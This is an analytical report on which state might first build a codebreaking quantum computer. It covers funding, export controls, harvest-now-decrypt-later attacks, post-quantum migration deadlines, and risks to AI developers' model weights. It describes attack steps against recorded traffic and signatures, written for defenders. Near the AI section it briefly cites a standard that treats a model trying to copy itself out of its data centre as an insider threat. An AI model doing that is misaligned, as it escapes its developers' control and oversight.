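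Lu Chao-Yang, a leading physicist at USTC, has estimated the real total at perhaps a quarter of the published one, or just under $4 billion. He is well placed to know, but he may not see provincial or military budgets. He also has a reason to make the sum sound small, since he complained in 2021 that Chinese researchers were "still waiting for the real money".

The true figure could also be higher than McKinsey's, because no public estimate includes military research and state-owned companies disclose little. In December 2025 China set up three regional funds with a combined 121.8 billion yuan (about $17.5 billion). Some reports call all of it quantum investment, but the funds also cover artificial intelligence, semiconductors and hydrogen.

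Federici counts about $5.1 billion of US federal spending from 2018 to 2024. Venture capitalists put another $4.9 billion into US quantum firms between 2012 and 2024, excluding the internal budgets of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. RAND found only $44 million of venture capital in Chinese start-ups, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024), though Origin Quantum alone raised $148 million in 2022. The United States has spent more than twice as much as China by Lu's estimate, but China may have spent more by McKinsey's, depending on the budgets of the large American companies. SCSP (2026) still compares roughly $15 billion in China with $6 billion of US government money and concludes that there is a funding gap. None of these totals separates computing from communication and sensing, so they are weak evidence about codebreaking.

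### The American measures of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14413, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), on 22 June. It sets up a national effort to develop a quantum computer large enough for scientific discovery and to deliver at least one to a Department of Energy site. The order sets no date for this machine, though news reports often give 2028 as its deadline. Its only 2028 deadline is for quantum sensors. The 2028 target for the computer comes from officials. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said it could be complete by then, Good Morning America reported. The day after the signing, the Energy Department announced the Quantum Genesis initiative, which aims for a "fault-tolerant, scientifically relevant" capability by 2028 (fault-tolerant means able to correct errors faster than they build up), according to the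 American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026).

A machine that met this target might still be unable to break encryption, because some useful scientific calculations need a smaller computer than codebreaking does.

Trump gave the Energy Secretary 90 days, until 20 September, to identify the technical specifications. By 19 December the department must explore partnerships with companies, and the Commerce Department must plan incentives, possibly including advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists. The order also provides for a national centre to measure the performance of quantum computers and for annual reports on what larger commercial machines mean for national security, but it includes no new money. Quantum companies were already competing to deliver such a computer and told Semafor that the order had not materially changed how they operate.

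In May the Commerce Department separately signed letters of intent, which are only plans to pay, with nine companies for a total of $2.013 billion, according to its notice *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026). Of that, $1 billion is for IBM to establish Anderon, a factory for superconducting quantum wafers, according to the Chicago Quantum Exchange, a research consortium to which IBM belongs. IBM has promised another $1 billion of its own. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries is to receive $375 million for a factory serving several types of qubit, Manufacturing Dive reports. The remaining $638 million is for Atom Computing, Diraq, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti. More than two-thirds of the total would pay for manufacturing capacity, which would matter most for having many machines. Google and IonQ are not among the nine companies.

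DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which assesses companies' progress. Trump's order tells agencies to share supply-chain findings from such programmes with the defence, commerce and energy departments. The government can therefore compare rival designs using information that the companies do not share with each other or the public. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2025) urged the German government to set up a similar initiative so that German and European companies could verify their progress.

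### How a government would get hold of a machine

If an American company built the first codebreaking computer, the US government would still need to get access to it. The simplest way would be to buy a machine or reserve time on one, and the Energy Department's plan would give the government a computer on its own premises. The Commerce Department is to take equity stakes in companies in return for the May funding. Manufacturing Dive reports that it will take stakes in only the seven computing firms, while The Next Web's *IBM lands $1bn as US backs nine quantum companies for $2bn* reports stakes in all nine. The stakes are small and non-controlling, so they would not let officials decide what a machine calculates. The June order does not give the government a right to requisition a machine either. Without an existing contract, the government would have to negotiate or rely on some other law,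 and either could take months.

China's government would have less to negotiate because it already owns the leading laboratories. Federici describes close ties between these laboratories, defence companies and the armed forces' procurement system. Baidu donated its laboratory to a public research academy in Beijing when it gave up quantum computing, and Alibaba gave its equipment to Zhejiang University. The delay between a working machine and its first use by the state might therefore be shorter in China than in the United States.

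Even with a shorter delay, Beijing may not have a plan to use a quantum computer. Parker (2024), a physicist at RAND, testified that China's plans for using quantum technology in military systems were much less clear than American plans. The commission for which Federici works presumes that China is racing to build a codebreaking computer and hiding its most advanced efforts, but it presents this as an assumption for policy, not a finding.

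### Why a lead in quantum communication says little about codebreaking

China is far ahead in quantum key distribution, which does not require a quantum computer. Its network is more than 10,000 kilometres long and has 145 backbone nodes, 20 city networks and ground stations that communicate with a satellite. On the line between Beijing and Shanghai, relay stations about 100 kilometres apart decrypt the key and re-encrypt it for the next stretch. The quantum state has to survive only until it reaches the next station, whereas a codebreaking computer would have to protect its logical qubits through the whole calculation.

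Some of China's experience with quantum communication carries over to computing. Pan's colleagues work on both, and building the network has given China trained engineers and domestic suppliers of optical parts. But the United States lags in communication partly because its government chose to focus on post-quantum cryptography instead. Communication research also distorts the usual rankings. MERICS notes that China now publishes more quantum papers than the United States, mostly because of its work on communication, while the United States still leads in computing.

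### Other builders and suppliers

Most of the specialised parts in American quantum computers come from allied countries. The companies and laboratories that RAND interviewed bought refrigerators from Finland, Britain and the Netherlands, laser diodes from Germany and amplifiers from Sweden. The Japanese company Nichia was the world's main source of diodes for blue lasers. China supplied ordinary electronics and optics, chiefly because they were cheap. Losing Chinese suppliers would raise costs, since some circuit boards and mirrors cost ten times as much from American makers, but it would not cut off any unique advanced component.

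These countries could also build the first machine themselves. France has Alice & Bob, whose cat-qubit design has the lowest published estimate of the physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048. MERICS puts total British, German, French, Dutch and EU pledges at $12 billion, more than the US government has spent to date, though this compares pledges with actual spending. Japan ranks second in quantum patents, behind the United States and ahead of China, according to ECIPE, while only two of the top 20 patent holders are EU organisations. Europe's weakness is private investment, so a promising company there may come to depend on American capital or customers.

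The Hoover Institution calls treating quantum computing as a race between two countries a "category error" and argues that the allied democracies can win if they work together. Their shared supply chain supports this argument. It also means that a European government could delay an American machine by withholding a component, or could be the first government with a claim on a quantum computer because a company in its own country had built it.

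### Export controls

The Wire China's *The Quantum Edge* (2022) reports that the United States began restricting Chinese quantum computing in November 2021, when the Commerce Department put eight Chinese organisations on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to anyone on that list. In May 2024 the department added 22 more organisations, including USTC and Origin Quantum.

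Other rules apply to the equipment, whoever buys it. By the end of 2024, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands required permits to export quantum computers, qubit devices and the components that control and measure qubits. Finland was preparing its own list of controlled items. The American, British and Canadian rules also cover the dilution refrigerators that cool superconducting chips, if they provide more than 600 microwatts of cooling power at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. Larger machines produce more heat and need more cooling, so in principle the limit should make large superconducting computers hard to build.

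Export controls have had mixed results. In 2022 Britain refused a licence for refrigerators from Oxford Instruments, and the Beijing academy that had wanted them bought three from Finland's Bluefors instead. MERICS found no evidence that such sales continued into 2024. By then QuantumCTek and a research centre in Anhui had begun factory production of a refrigerator with 450 microwatts of cooling power, and the centre was developing one with 1,000, well above the export limit. Days after the 2024 listing, Origin Quantum announced that it could make a microwave connector it had previously bought from Japan.

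The refrigerator rules also do little to restrict neutral-atom computers, which depend on lasers instead. MERICS observed that Western restrictions were not focused on specialised lasers, and Federici reports that companies in Wuhan supplied the high-end lasers for Hanyuan-1. If neutral atoms prove to be the best route to a codebreaking machine, the controls will have mostly targeted the wrong equipment.

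Chinese machines still depended heavily on imported cooling, optical and control equipment in late 2025, which is the best evidence that export controls have some effect. Replacing a foreign part takes time even when it succeeds, and Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of MERICS considers the Chinese refrigerators less sophisticated than those from Bluefors. Nobody has shown how many months the restrictions have delayed China, and part of the delay will disappear as domestic suppliers improve. In 2022, RAND's researchers advised against controls because controls would impede the international collaboration that drives the science. Elias Huber, who studies Chinese quantum research at Peking University, says separate supply chains would leave Washington with very little leverage over China later.

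### What the forecasters expect

The physicist John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks the gap is very small. "China is definitely very competitive in this," he told Bloomberg News in December 2025, adding that people should be concerned about "a real race". OODA Loop's *Nobel Winner Warns China Is 'Nanoseconds' Behind in Quantum Race* summarises the interview. The "nanoseconds" in the headline is a figure of speech. Martinis thought useful quantum computers were five to ten years away.

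SCSP sees a clearer but shrinking American lead and stresses error correction. The Washington think tank ITIF (2024) also concluded that China lagged in computing. Olivier Ezratty, who wrote a reference book on quantum technologies, told The Wire China that American consultants and others amplify the Chinese threat because it justifies more investment at home. That is a reason to discount some of the warnings. It also gives some weight to SCSP's finding, because an organisation that warns of a funding gap has little to gain from overstating the American lead.

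Even if the gap is real, a lead of about a year would be a weak guide to who finishes first, because nobody can predict either country's date that precisely. As an illustration, suppose the expected American date is one year earlier than the Chinese one, and each date has a standard deviation of three years. If the two dates vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 4.2 years, and the United States has a 59% chance of finishing first. An expected lead of three years would raise that to 76%. Some obstacles would delay both countries alike, which makes the leader more likely to finish first. If these account for half of the variance in each date, a one-year lead gives a 63% chance.

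An American company is most likely to build the first codebreaking quantum computer, by a modest margin. The US government also has the best chance of being the first government with access, particularly if it signs contracts before the machine works. The two countries' chances of being first to use one secretly are closer, since a Chinese state laboratory could go from a working machine to a decrypted message without involving a private company. China's quantum communication network shows that it can deploy quantum equipment on a national scale, but to deploy codebreaking computers on that scale, it would first need a design it could manufacture from domestic parts.

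## What stored and future communications would be exposed

A government with a codebreaking quantum computer could read traffic that spies recorded years earlier. It could also forge digital signatures from the day the machine worked. The damage from either would depend on what traffic the government had stored, how many keys its machines could break and how far its targets had migrated to post-quantum cryptography.

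### Reading and forging

A spy who reads recorded traffic copies the data in transit without the sender noticing, and the sender can't take the copy back later. Forging requires contact with the target, for example by delivering a fake software update or relaying messages between two computers while posing as each to the other. This can leave traces, and a victim who notices them can replace the key.

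Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* describes how an attacker would derive a server's private key from its public key, forge authentication certificates (signed files that tie a public key to a name) and log in as a privileged user. The attacker could then alter or destroy data as well as collect it.

A signing key is often much more valuable to an attacker than a session key. A session key decrypts one conversation, whereas a manufacturer may sign every update for a product with the same key for years. Anyone who recovers that key can sign a malicious update that every one of those devices would accept. Many signing keys are RSA keys, and the machine in Gidney's 2025 estimate could break only about 50 of those a year. The owner of such a slow machine might therefore gain more by forging signatures than by decrypting conversations.

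The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, calls this danger "trust now, exploit later", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. It is worst for equipment that is hard to update. For example, a satellite launched in 2027 that can check only elliptic-curve signatures would still accept a forged command in 2037. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA warned in December 2026 that new devices may need costly hardware replacements if they lack quantum-resistant protection for their firmware and their "hardware roots of trust", the built-in keys a device uses to check its own software.

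### Harvest now, decrypt later

Recording encrypted traffic in order to read it once a codebreaking machine exists is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". It takes five steps.

1. **Interception.** The agency copies traffic from an undersea cable, a satellite link or a hacked telephone company. It must catch the opening exchange of each connection, in which the two sides send their public keys. Without those, a recording of the AES-encrypted data that follows is useless even to the owner of a quantum computer.
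2. **Storage.** A billion encrypted messages of 100 kilobytes each fill 100 terabytes, or five large hard drives. Storing everything is another matter. The world's internet traffic amounts to hundreds of exabytes a month, and each hundred exabytes would fill five million such drives.
3. **Selection.** The agency can't read the content yet, but it can usually see which addresses communicated, when and how much. It uses this to choose what to keep and, later, what to decrypt.
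4. **Breaking one session key.** The quantum computer runs Shor's algorithm on one of the recorded public keys and finds the matching private key. An ordinary computer combines this with the other side's public key to get the session key.
5. **Reading.** Decrypting the data with the session key takes an ordinary computer moments. Analysts or software then have to translate the text and work out what it means. They may also find another layer of encryption inside.

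Officials have said that states already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, but the published evidence is weaker than their statements. The NSA said in December 2026 that adversaries were doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, but the coverage cites no particular case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol and US Spending Watchdog Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* says only that some governments are "rumored" to be doing it. In October 2026, NSA (2026) announced a joint advisory on hackers linked to the Chinese government who steal sensitive data. The thefts show that these hackers have access to valuable networks, but not that they keep encrypted data they can't read.

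The best public evidence concerns the United States itself. Surveillance rules that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 allowed the NSA to keep encrypted communications for as long as they might be useful for codebreaking, although it had to delete many unencrypted ones sooner. Other leaked documents described an NSA research programme that included work on a codebreaking quantum computer. The leaks also showed that storage was limited at the time. Britain's GCHQ kept the full content of tapped cable traffic for about three days unless an analyst or a filter picked it out.

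Governments also plan openly for future decryption. The European Commission has promised to support research into new decryption capacities for the police agency Europol after 2030, with quantum computing in mind. This plan concerns lawful access to evidence and does not prove that harvesting is taking place. Still, the first three steps need only equipment that large intelligence agencies already have, and it would be surprising if none of them saved selected foreign traffic to decrypt later. Nobody outside those agencies knows how much they have saved or from whom.

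### Venona

Governments have decrypted old intercepted messages before. The best-documented case is Venona, an American project to decrypt Soviet telegrams from the 1940s. Soviet diplomats and spies encrypted their messages with one-time pads, which are pages of random numbers. The method is unbreakable if nobody uses a page twice, but in early 1942 the Soviet manufacturer printed thousands of pages in duplicate.

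The US Army had been collecting copies of Soviet telegrams and began trying to decrypt them in February 1943. Its codebreakers found signs of duplicated encryption keys that year, but the linguist Meredith Gardner did not read substantial parts of the spy traffic until 1946. That December he deciphered a 1944 telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. Later decrypts led investigators to the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950 to having passed bomb designs to Moscow. The project ran until 1980, when the telegrams were more than thirty years old.

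Venona shows that a message can keep its value for years, since codebreakers used old telegrams to identify spies who were still active. But even a successful attack may yield little. Out of hundreds of thousands of intercepted telegrams, the codebreakers read about 3,000, many only in part. They could read nearly half of the 1944 messages between the KGB's New York office and Moscow, but under 2% of those from 1942. Soviet agents told Moscow about Venona in the late 1940s, but changing ciphers then could not protect the telegrams already intercepted.

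Venona is an imperfect comparison because it depended on a mistake by the sender, and the Americans could read only messages encrypted with the duplicated pages. The owner of a quantum computer could choose which recordings to attack and would not have to rely on such a mistake.

### How many keys a machine could break

One machine of IonQ's design, taking 25.7 days per attempt, would break about 14 keys a year if every attempt succeeded. Some attempts would probably fail, so the expected number is six to nine. A machine that took 10 minutes per key could break about 52,000 a year, more than twice as many as one of Google's design.

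How much the agency can read with each key depends on how the target set up its encryption. In an older method that many websites used, the browser encrypted a secret with the server's permanent RSA key, and both sides derived the session key from that secret. An attacker who breaks the permanent key can read every recorded connection made to that server while the key was in use.

Forward secrecy prevents an attacker who later steals or breaks a permanent key from using it to decrypt recorded traffic. Each side generates a new key pair for each connection and deletes the private key afterwards. The permanent key only signs the exchange. A quantum computer can attack the temporary keys too, but it has to break them one connection at a time. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web traffic, dropped the older RSA key exchange, which lacks forward secrecy.

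Suppose a foreign ministry's server handles 1,000 connections a day, or 365,000 a year. If it uses the older method with one RSA key for the whole year, an attacker needs to break only that key. With forward secrecy, the attacker would need to break 365,000 keys. That would take about seven years for the machine that breaks a key in 10 minutes, and about 26,000 years for one that breaks 14 keys a year. This is why Europol, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, urges organisations to enforce forward secrecy, disable old protocols and delete sensitive data they no longer need before they adopt post-quantum cryptography.

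Breaking one key exposes more communications in some cases than in others. Two offices may send hours of traffic through one encrypted tunnel before they change its key. People who encrypt their email often keep the same key for years, and to save computing time, some servers reuse keys that are meant to be temporary.

An attacker who can break only a few keys has to choose them well, and AI could help. The odds in the following example are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Suppose one recorded connection in 1,000 contains something valuable. An agency that broke 14 keys a year, picked at random, would find one such connection in about 70 years. If software that studied the addresses, times and sizes of messages could raise the odds to one in 20, the agency would find one every 17 months. With 52,000 keys a year, the same improvement would raise the annual yield from 52 valuable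 connections to 2,600.

AI would also help after decryption. An agency that decrypts 52,000 connections a year must then read them, and language models can translate and summarise far more text than a staff of linguists. Most of the clinical, laboratory and industrial data that thieves take today would not justify an analyst's time, but War on the Rocks argues that automated sorting raises its value.

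### Which secrets last long enough to matter

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is migrating fast enough. Let x be the number of years its information must stay secret, y the number of years until it finishes migration, and z the number of years until a codebreaking machine exists. The organisation has a problem if

x + y > z

The last message with vulnerable encryption will be sent y years from now and must stay secret for another x years. If a quantum computer that can break the encryption arrives in z years, before that secrecy period ends, anyone with a recording has up to x + y − z years in which the content still matters.

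The table counts from the end of 2026 and uses two possible dates for the machine, 2032 and 2041. The periods of secrecy are assumptions. The US government usually declassifies records automatically after 25 years, a weapon may stay in service for 40 years, and a payment card expires after about three. The systems that carry the cable and the design migrate by the end of 2031, while the payment company finishes migrating at the end of 2035.

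| Information | Secrecy needed (x) | Migration (y) | x + y | Exposure if the machine exists at the end of 2032 (z = 6) | Exposure if it exists at the end of 2041 (z = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic cable | 25 years | 5 years | 30 years | 24 years | 15 years |
| Weapons design | 40 years | 5 years | 45 years | 39 years | 30 years |
| Card payment | 3 years | 9 years | 12 years | 6 years | None |

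The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026) reports that GAO gives a low probability to a codebreaking machine in the next ten years. The later date is therefore the likelier of the two, but even then the cable and the weapons design fail the test by many years. The payment company passes with the later date, and would narrowly pass with the earlier one if it finished by the end of 2029. Forgery is a greater risk to the company, because approved payments don't need to stay secret for long, but once a machine exists, a thief could forge approvals on any system that still relied on the old signatures.

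The inequality is a way to estimate when information is at risk, but it leaves out how many keys an attacker can break. A government that could break only 14 keys a year would be unlikely to break one to get a card number. Migrating to new encryption also cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded. A cable sent in 2016 that must stay secret for 25 years will remain sensitive until 2041, however quickly the foreign ministry changes its encryption now.

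### The migration deadlines

Once a government's rivals have switched their key exchange to ML-KEM, it can't read their new messages even if it has the world's only quantum computer capable of codebreaking, provided ML-KEM holds. During the change, many systems use a hybrid method, in which the two sides agree on one secret by elliptic curves and another by ML-KEM and derive the session key from both, so an attacker has to break both. Longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys are no substitute for switching, as NSA (2024) tells operators.

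The American deadlines come from different documents, though news reports often conflate them. President Trump's Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) covers "high value assets" and "high impact systems", the civilian government systems whose compromise would do the most harm. It directs the budget office to require post-quantum key exchange on them by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and it contains no 2035 deadline.

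Two days later, a memo from the budget office's director, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), repeated the dates of 2030 and 2031 and extended them to other systems with highly sensitive data. It gave agencies until 2035 for the rest, depending on risk and on what vendors offer by then. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* traces the 2035 goal to a 2022 presidential memorandum.

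The order puts key exchange first, which makes sense because each year of delay in replacing it adds another year of recorded traffic that a quantum computer could later read. A new signature method only has to be in place before such a computer works. However, for long-lived equipment whose signature checks cannot be updated, buyers have to choose the method at the time of purchase.

NIST set a related schedule in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030, meaning organisations may use them only at their own risk, and disallow them under its standards after 2035. NIST also notes that past changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. It published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at that pace they would reach full use between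 2034 and 2044.

The deadlines in the order and the memo do not apply to national security systems, which handle classified and military information. The NSA requires new commercial equipment for these systems to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. Stern (2026), in slides for the National Cryptologic Foundation, lists all equipment as capable of quantum resistance by 2030 and all systems as actually resistant by 2031. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* likewise gives the armed forces until the end of 2030 to phase out systems that cannot support post-quantum cryptography and until the end of 2031 to use it everywhere, with some exceptions.

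Google has set a 2029 deadline for moving its products to quantum-resistant encryption, according to War on the Rocks. Infosecurity Magazine describes 2029 as Google's prediction of when a quantum computer could break current encryption. A company can set an early deadline as a precaution, so the date is weak evidence of when such a computer will exist.

| Who sets the plan | Next step | Priority systems | Remaining systems |
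|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian government | Pilots and early migration, 2027 to 2028 | Key exchange by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| US national security systems | New purchases from 2027 | Unsuitable equipment out by end of 2030 | Use required by end of 2031 |
| European Union | National plans by end of 2026 | High-risk uses by end of 2030 | Medium-risk uses by end of 2035 |
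| United Kingdom | Plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Google | None announced | 2029 | 2029 |

The European dates come from a roadmap that EU member states agreed in June 2025, and the British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre. Both sets of dates are guidance, and neither the EU nor the UK can enforce them across the economy as the US government can instruct its own agencies.

China is developing its own algorithms. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from researchers worldwide, six months after NIST had published finished standards. Chinese designers can learn from the American competition, so they may need less than the eight years NIST took. No national deadline comparable to the American ones is publicly known, and outsiders know even less about the Chinese military's progress.

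### How far the US government has got

GAO checked whether 24 major agencies had followed three practices to prepare for migration, and none had fully done so. The practices are making an inventory of vulnerable systems, estimating the cost of replacing their cryptography, and testing the replacements.

One agency had a complete, prioritised inventory. Another 21 had partial ones, one had barely started and one had none. Biometric Update reports that most inventories left out some high-value or high-impact systems, which have the earliest deadlines. No agency had a full estimate of the cost. Twenty-three agencies had done no testing, and the remaining one had researched vendors' products without trying any.

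Federal agencies haven't fully prepared for the transition to post-quantum cryptography, mostly for practical reasons. Eighteen agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) they lacked expertise in cryptography, and only five used automated tools to find and check where they used it, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Federal Agencies Haven’t Fully Prepared for PQC Transition*. One department's unclassified systems support more than 4 million devices, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*. The White House estimates a total cost of about $7.1 billion for priority systems, much of it to replace old equipment that cannot run the new algorithms. That total may well be wrong because the agencies' own cost estimates are incomplete.

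GAO's findings cover February 2024 to September 2025, before the June 2026 order, so they describe how agencies behaved without firm deadlines. Vought's memo gave each agency until 22 October 2026 to submit a migration plan, which is easier to produce than a complete inventory. Agencies that had not tested any products by late 2025 have about five years to convert their most important systems, and some of them will probably miss the 2030 date.

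Web traffic is much further along in the switch to post-quantum encryption, because a few browser makers and network companies can change most of it through software updates. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the network company Cloudflare showing that more than half of the web traffic people generate already uses it. The researchers all have ties to a company that sells post-quantum products, but the paper isn't promoting them here, since it calls web connections the easiest case. Remote login, private networks, and software and firmware signing are harder to change, and some of the keys involved stay in use for more than a decade.

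Migration also depends on the new algorithms remaining secure. In November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. MeriTalk reports that a panel of independent cryptographers found the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, and that the panel and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to continue migrating. They also advised building systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, which could spare organisations a second migration lasting years.

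### Would the first state read everything?

The first government to have a codebreaking quantum computer could in practice read only a small part of the world's communications, although the old public-key methods would in principle all fail together. War on the Rocks goes further, describing "Q-Day", when such a machine first exists, as the day everything encrypted under the old assumptions becomes readable.

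A state with a quantum computer capable of breaking public-key encryption could read only the communications it had intercepted, and only if the recordings included the initial key exchange intact. Recordings of connections that already used ML-KEM would be useless to it, and their share grows every year. Messages encrypted with AES keys delivered by courier, a method some military and diplomatic networks use, would also be useless to it. The computer would not help decrypt a laptop's disk if the key comes from a password and no public-key method is involved.

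How much of the rest the government could read depends on how many keys it could break. A hundred machines that each take 10 minutes per key could break about 5 million keys a year, and a popular website can open more connections than that in a day. With forward secrecy, the government would have to leave nearly all of its stored recordings unread. It would start with a few thousand targets, such as a foreign minister's correspondence in the week before a summit or the private network of an arms manufacturer.

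However, a government that can forge signatures need not break every session key. Suppose a mail server holds ten years of messages in readable form. By breaking one key, the government could forge the administrator's credentials and copy the archive, whereas decrypting the same messages from recorded traffic would take hundreds of thousands of session keys. It would run a greater risk of discovery, and the server's other defences might stop it. So the claim that the first state with such a machine would read everything is wrong about recorded traffic, but a slow machine could expose more messages than the number of keys it breaks would suggest if the target still trusts signatures the machine can forge.

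### When rivals migrate at different speeds

Suppose a country gets a fast quantum computer at the end of 2033. If its rival switched all its key exchanges by the end of 2030, the newest message the country can decrypt is three years old, and the stored messages lose value every year. If the rival takes until the end of 2038, the country can read selected new messages for five years. It can also forge signatures wherever the rival has not replaced them. In this example, the rival's migration date affects the value of the lead more than getting the machine a year or two earlier or later would.

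The first country to build a quantum computer that can break current encryption may itself be slow to migrate to post-quantum encryption. If a second country finishes its own in 2035, the first loses its advantage, and all its systems that have not migrated are open to attack. Building the computer does not protect the builder's own communications. That requires migration, which a country can complete without owning a quantum computer.

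Spies can also see from published deadlines how long they have left to record vulnerable traffic. An intelligence agency that expects a rival to change its key exchange by 2030 has a reason to record as much as it can before then, even if its own quantum computer is ten years away.

In the United States, private companies may be more exposed than the government. The June order's deadlines bind federal agencies, but Washington is only asking banks, utilities and hospitals to migrate, according to War on the Rocks. The order does tell regulators to propose a rule that would make many government contractors comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. R Street Institute's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in the United States* considers a uniform transition unlikely, because the owners of critical infrastructure differ widely in money and technical skill. China's government has more direct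 control over its banks and telephone companies and could order them to switch together, but it first needs finished standards and products.

A country's secrets can also be exposed through its allies. If Washington shares a secret with an ally that adopts post-quantum encryption five years later than the United States, an eavesdropper can record it on the ally's network and try to decrypt it later with a quantum computer. This may be one reason the order directs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms.

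The countries most at risk are those that have no quantum computer, migrate late and hold secrets that must be kept for decades. The United States and China could both read these countries' old traffic without having to fear the same in return. The published record does not show which of the two is more exposed to the other. The United States has finished standards and firm deadlines, but its large private sector may lag. Nobody outside the two governments knows how much of the other's traffic each has stored.

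## What quantum codebreaking would mean for AI developers

A quantum computer that can break codes is first of all a problem for AI security, which means protecting AI systems, and the secrets behind them, from theft and tampering. AI safety is about the harm a system may do through its own behaviour or in the hands of its users. The two overlap when somebody steals a dangerous model, because a thief with the weights can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. They also overlap when the model itself threatens security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for frontier developers, treats a model that tries to copy itself out of its data centre as a kind of insider threat.

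### Which assets are at risk

| Asset | Danger from decryption | Danger from forgery | Out of reach of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if the developer copies them over a vulnerable link | Yes, a forged login or hardware report could release them | Weights carried by hand on a disk encrypted with AES |
| Training methods | Partly, through code and documents sent over networks | Yes, through a forged login to the code archive | Whatever staff remember or say aloud |
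| Research messages | Yes | Yes, through a forged login to the message archive | Conversations in a room |
| User data | Yes, and some of it stays sensitive for decades | Yes, a fake server could collect new conversations | Data that nobody recorded and the company has deleted |
| Software updates | Little, since customers receive them anyway | Yes, this is the main danger | Updates checked with post-quantum signatures |
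| Chip firmware | Little | Yes, this is the main danger | Firmware that nobody can change after manufacture |

Training methods are the hardest of these to protect with encryption. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some are compact enough to leak in a conversation or from a visible screen, whereas a quantum computer could recover only what someone had written down and sent.

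### Copying weights between two data centres

Suppose a developer trains a model in one data centre and copies its two terabytes of weights to another. The link uses TLS 1.3 with an elliptic-curve key exchange and AES-256. A foreign intelligence agency has tapped the fibre.

1. Each data centre generates a temporary key pair and sends the other its public key. Both derive the same AES-256 session key.
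2. The sending side encrypts the weights with the session key and transmits them. At 100 gigabits a second this takes just under three minutes.
3. The agency records the opening exchange and the two terabytes that follow. They fit on one ordinary hard drive.
4. Years later, the agency runs Shor's algorithm on one of the two public keys, finds the matching private key and uses it to work out the session key.
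5. The agency decrypts the weights. To run the model it also needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights.

Every part of a harvest-now, decrypt-later attack except the quantum computation already works. In *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted sessions on a test machine and gave their software the private key that a quantum computer would have found. The software recovered the session keys and decrypted the recordings for every protocol they tried. Their traffic never left the machine, so no data was lost in transit, and recordings from a real tap would be less complete. They also left out the cost of getting access to the fibre, which may be the hardest part of the attack.

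The number of keys the agency has to break depends on the link's settings. TLS 1.3 can change its session key during a long transfer, but it calculates each new key from the old one, so breaking the opening exchange gives the agency all of them. SSH, a protocol that administrators use for remote login and file transfer, can instead run a new key exchange. If it did so after every gigabyte, the two terabytes would be encrypted with 2,000 keys. A machine of Google's superconducting design would need about a month to break them all, while one of IonQ's trapped-ion design would need more than two centuries. An agency that broke only some of the keys would have fragments of a model, and nobody has established how useful those would be.

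Post-quantum key exchange blocks the attack at the step that the quantum computer performs. If the two data centres use a hybrid exchange, Shor's algorithm still finds the elliptic-curve secret but not the ML-KEM one, so the agency cannot derive the AES-256 key for the two terabytes of ciphertext it holds.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for two encryption devices in a row on links between sites, each from a different supplier. This protects against a flaw in one product, but if both devices used elliptic curves, a quantum attacker would only have to break two keys instead of one. The draft's rule for large transfers is more effective. It requires staff to carry model weights between the most protected areas on encrypted physical media, so a wiretapper has nothing to record. A developer could also encrypt the file with a separate AES key before sending it, which would defeat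 the attack unless that key had also crossed a vulnerable link.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Recorded weights may be worth little by the time anyone can decrypt them. Developers replace their best models within months, and once a model of the same ability is free to download, a stolen one has hardly any value. Training methods also improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, based on models tested from 2012 to 2023. The table shows how much a thief would save over time if that trend continued, for a model that cost $200 million to train, roughly the reported figure for Google's Gemini Ultra.

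| Time between theft and decryption | Cost of training an equally capable model by then |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $154 million |
| 1 year | $71 million |
| 3 years | $8.8 million |
| 6 years | $390,000 |

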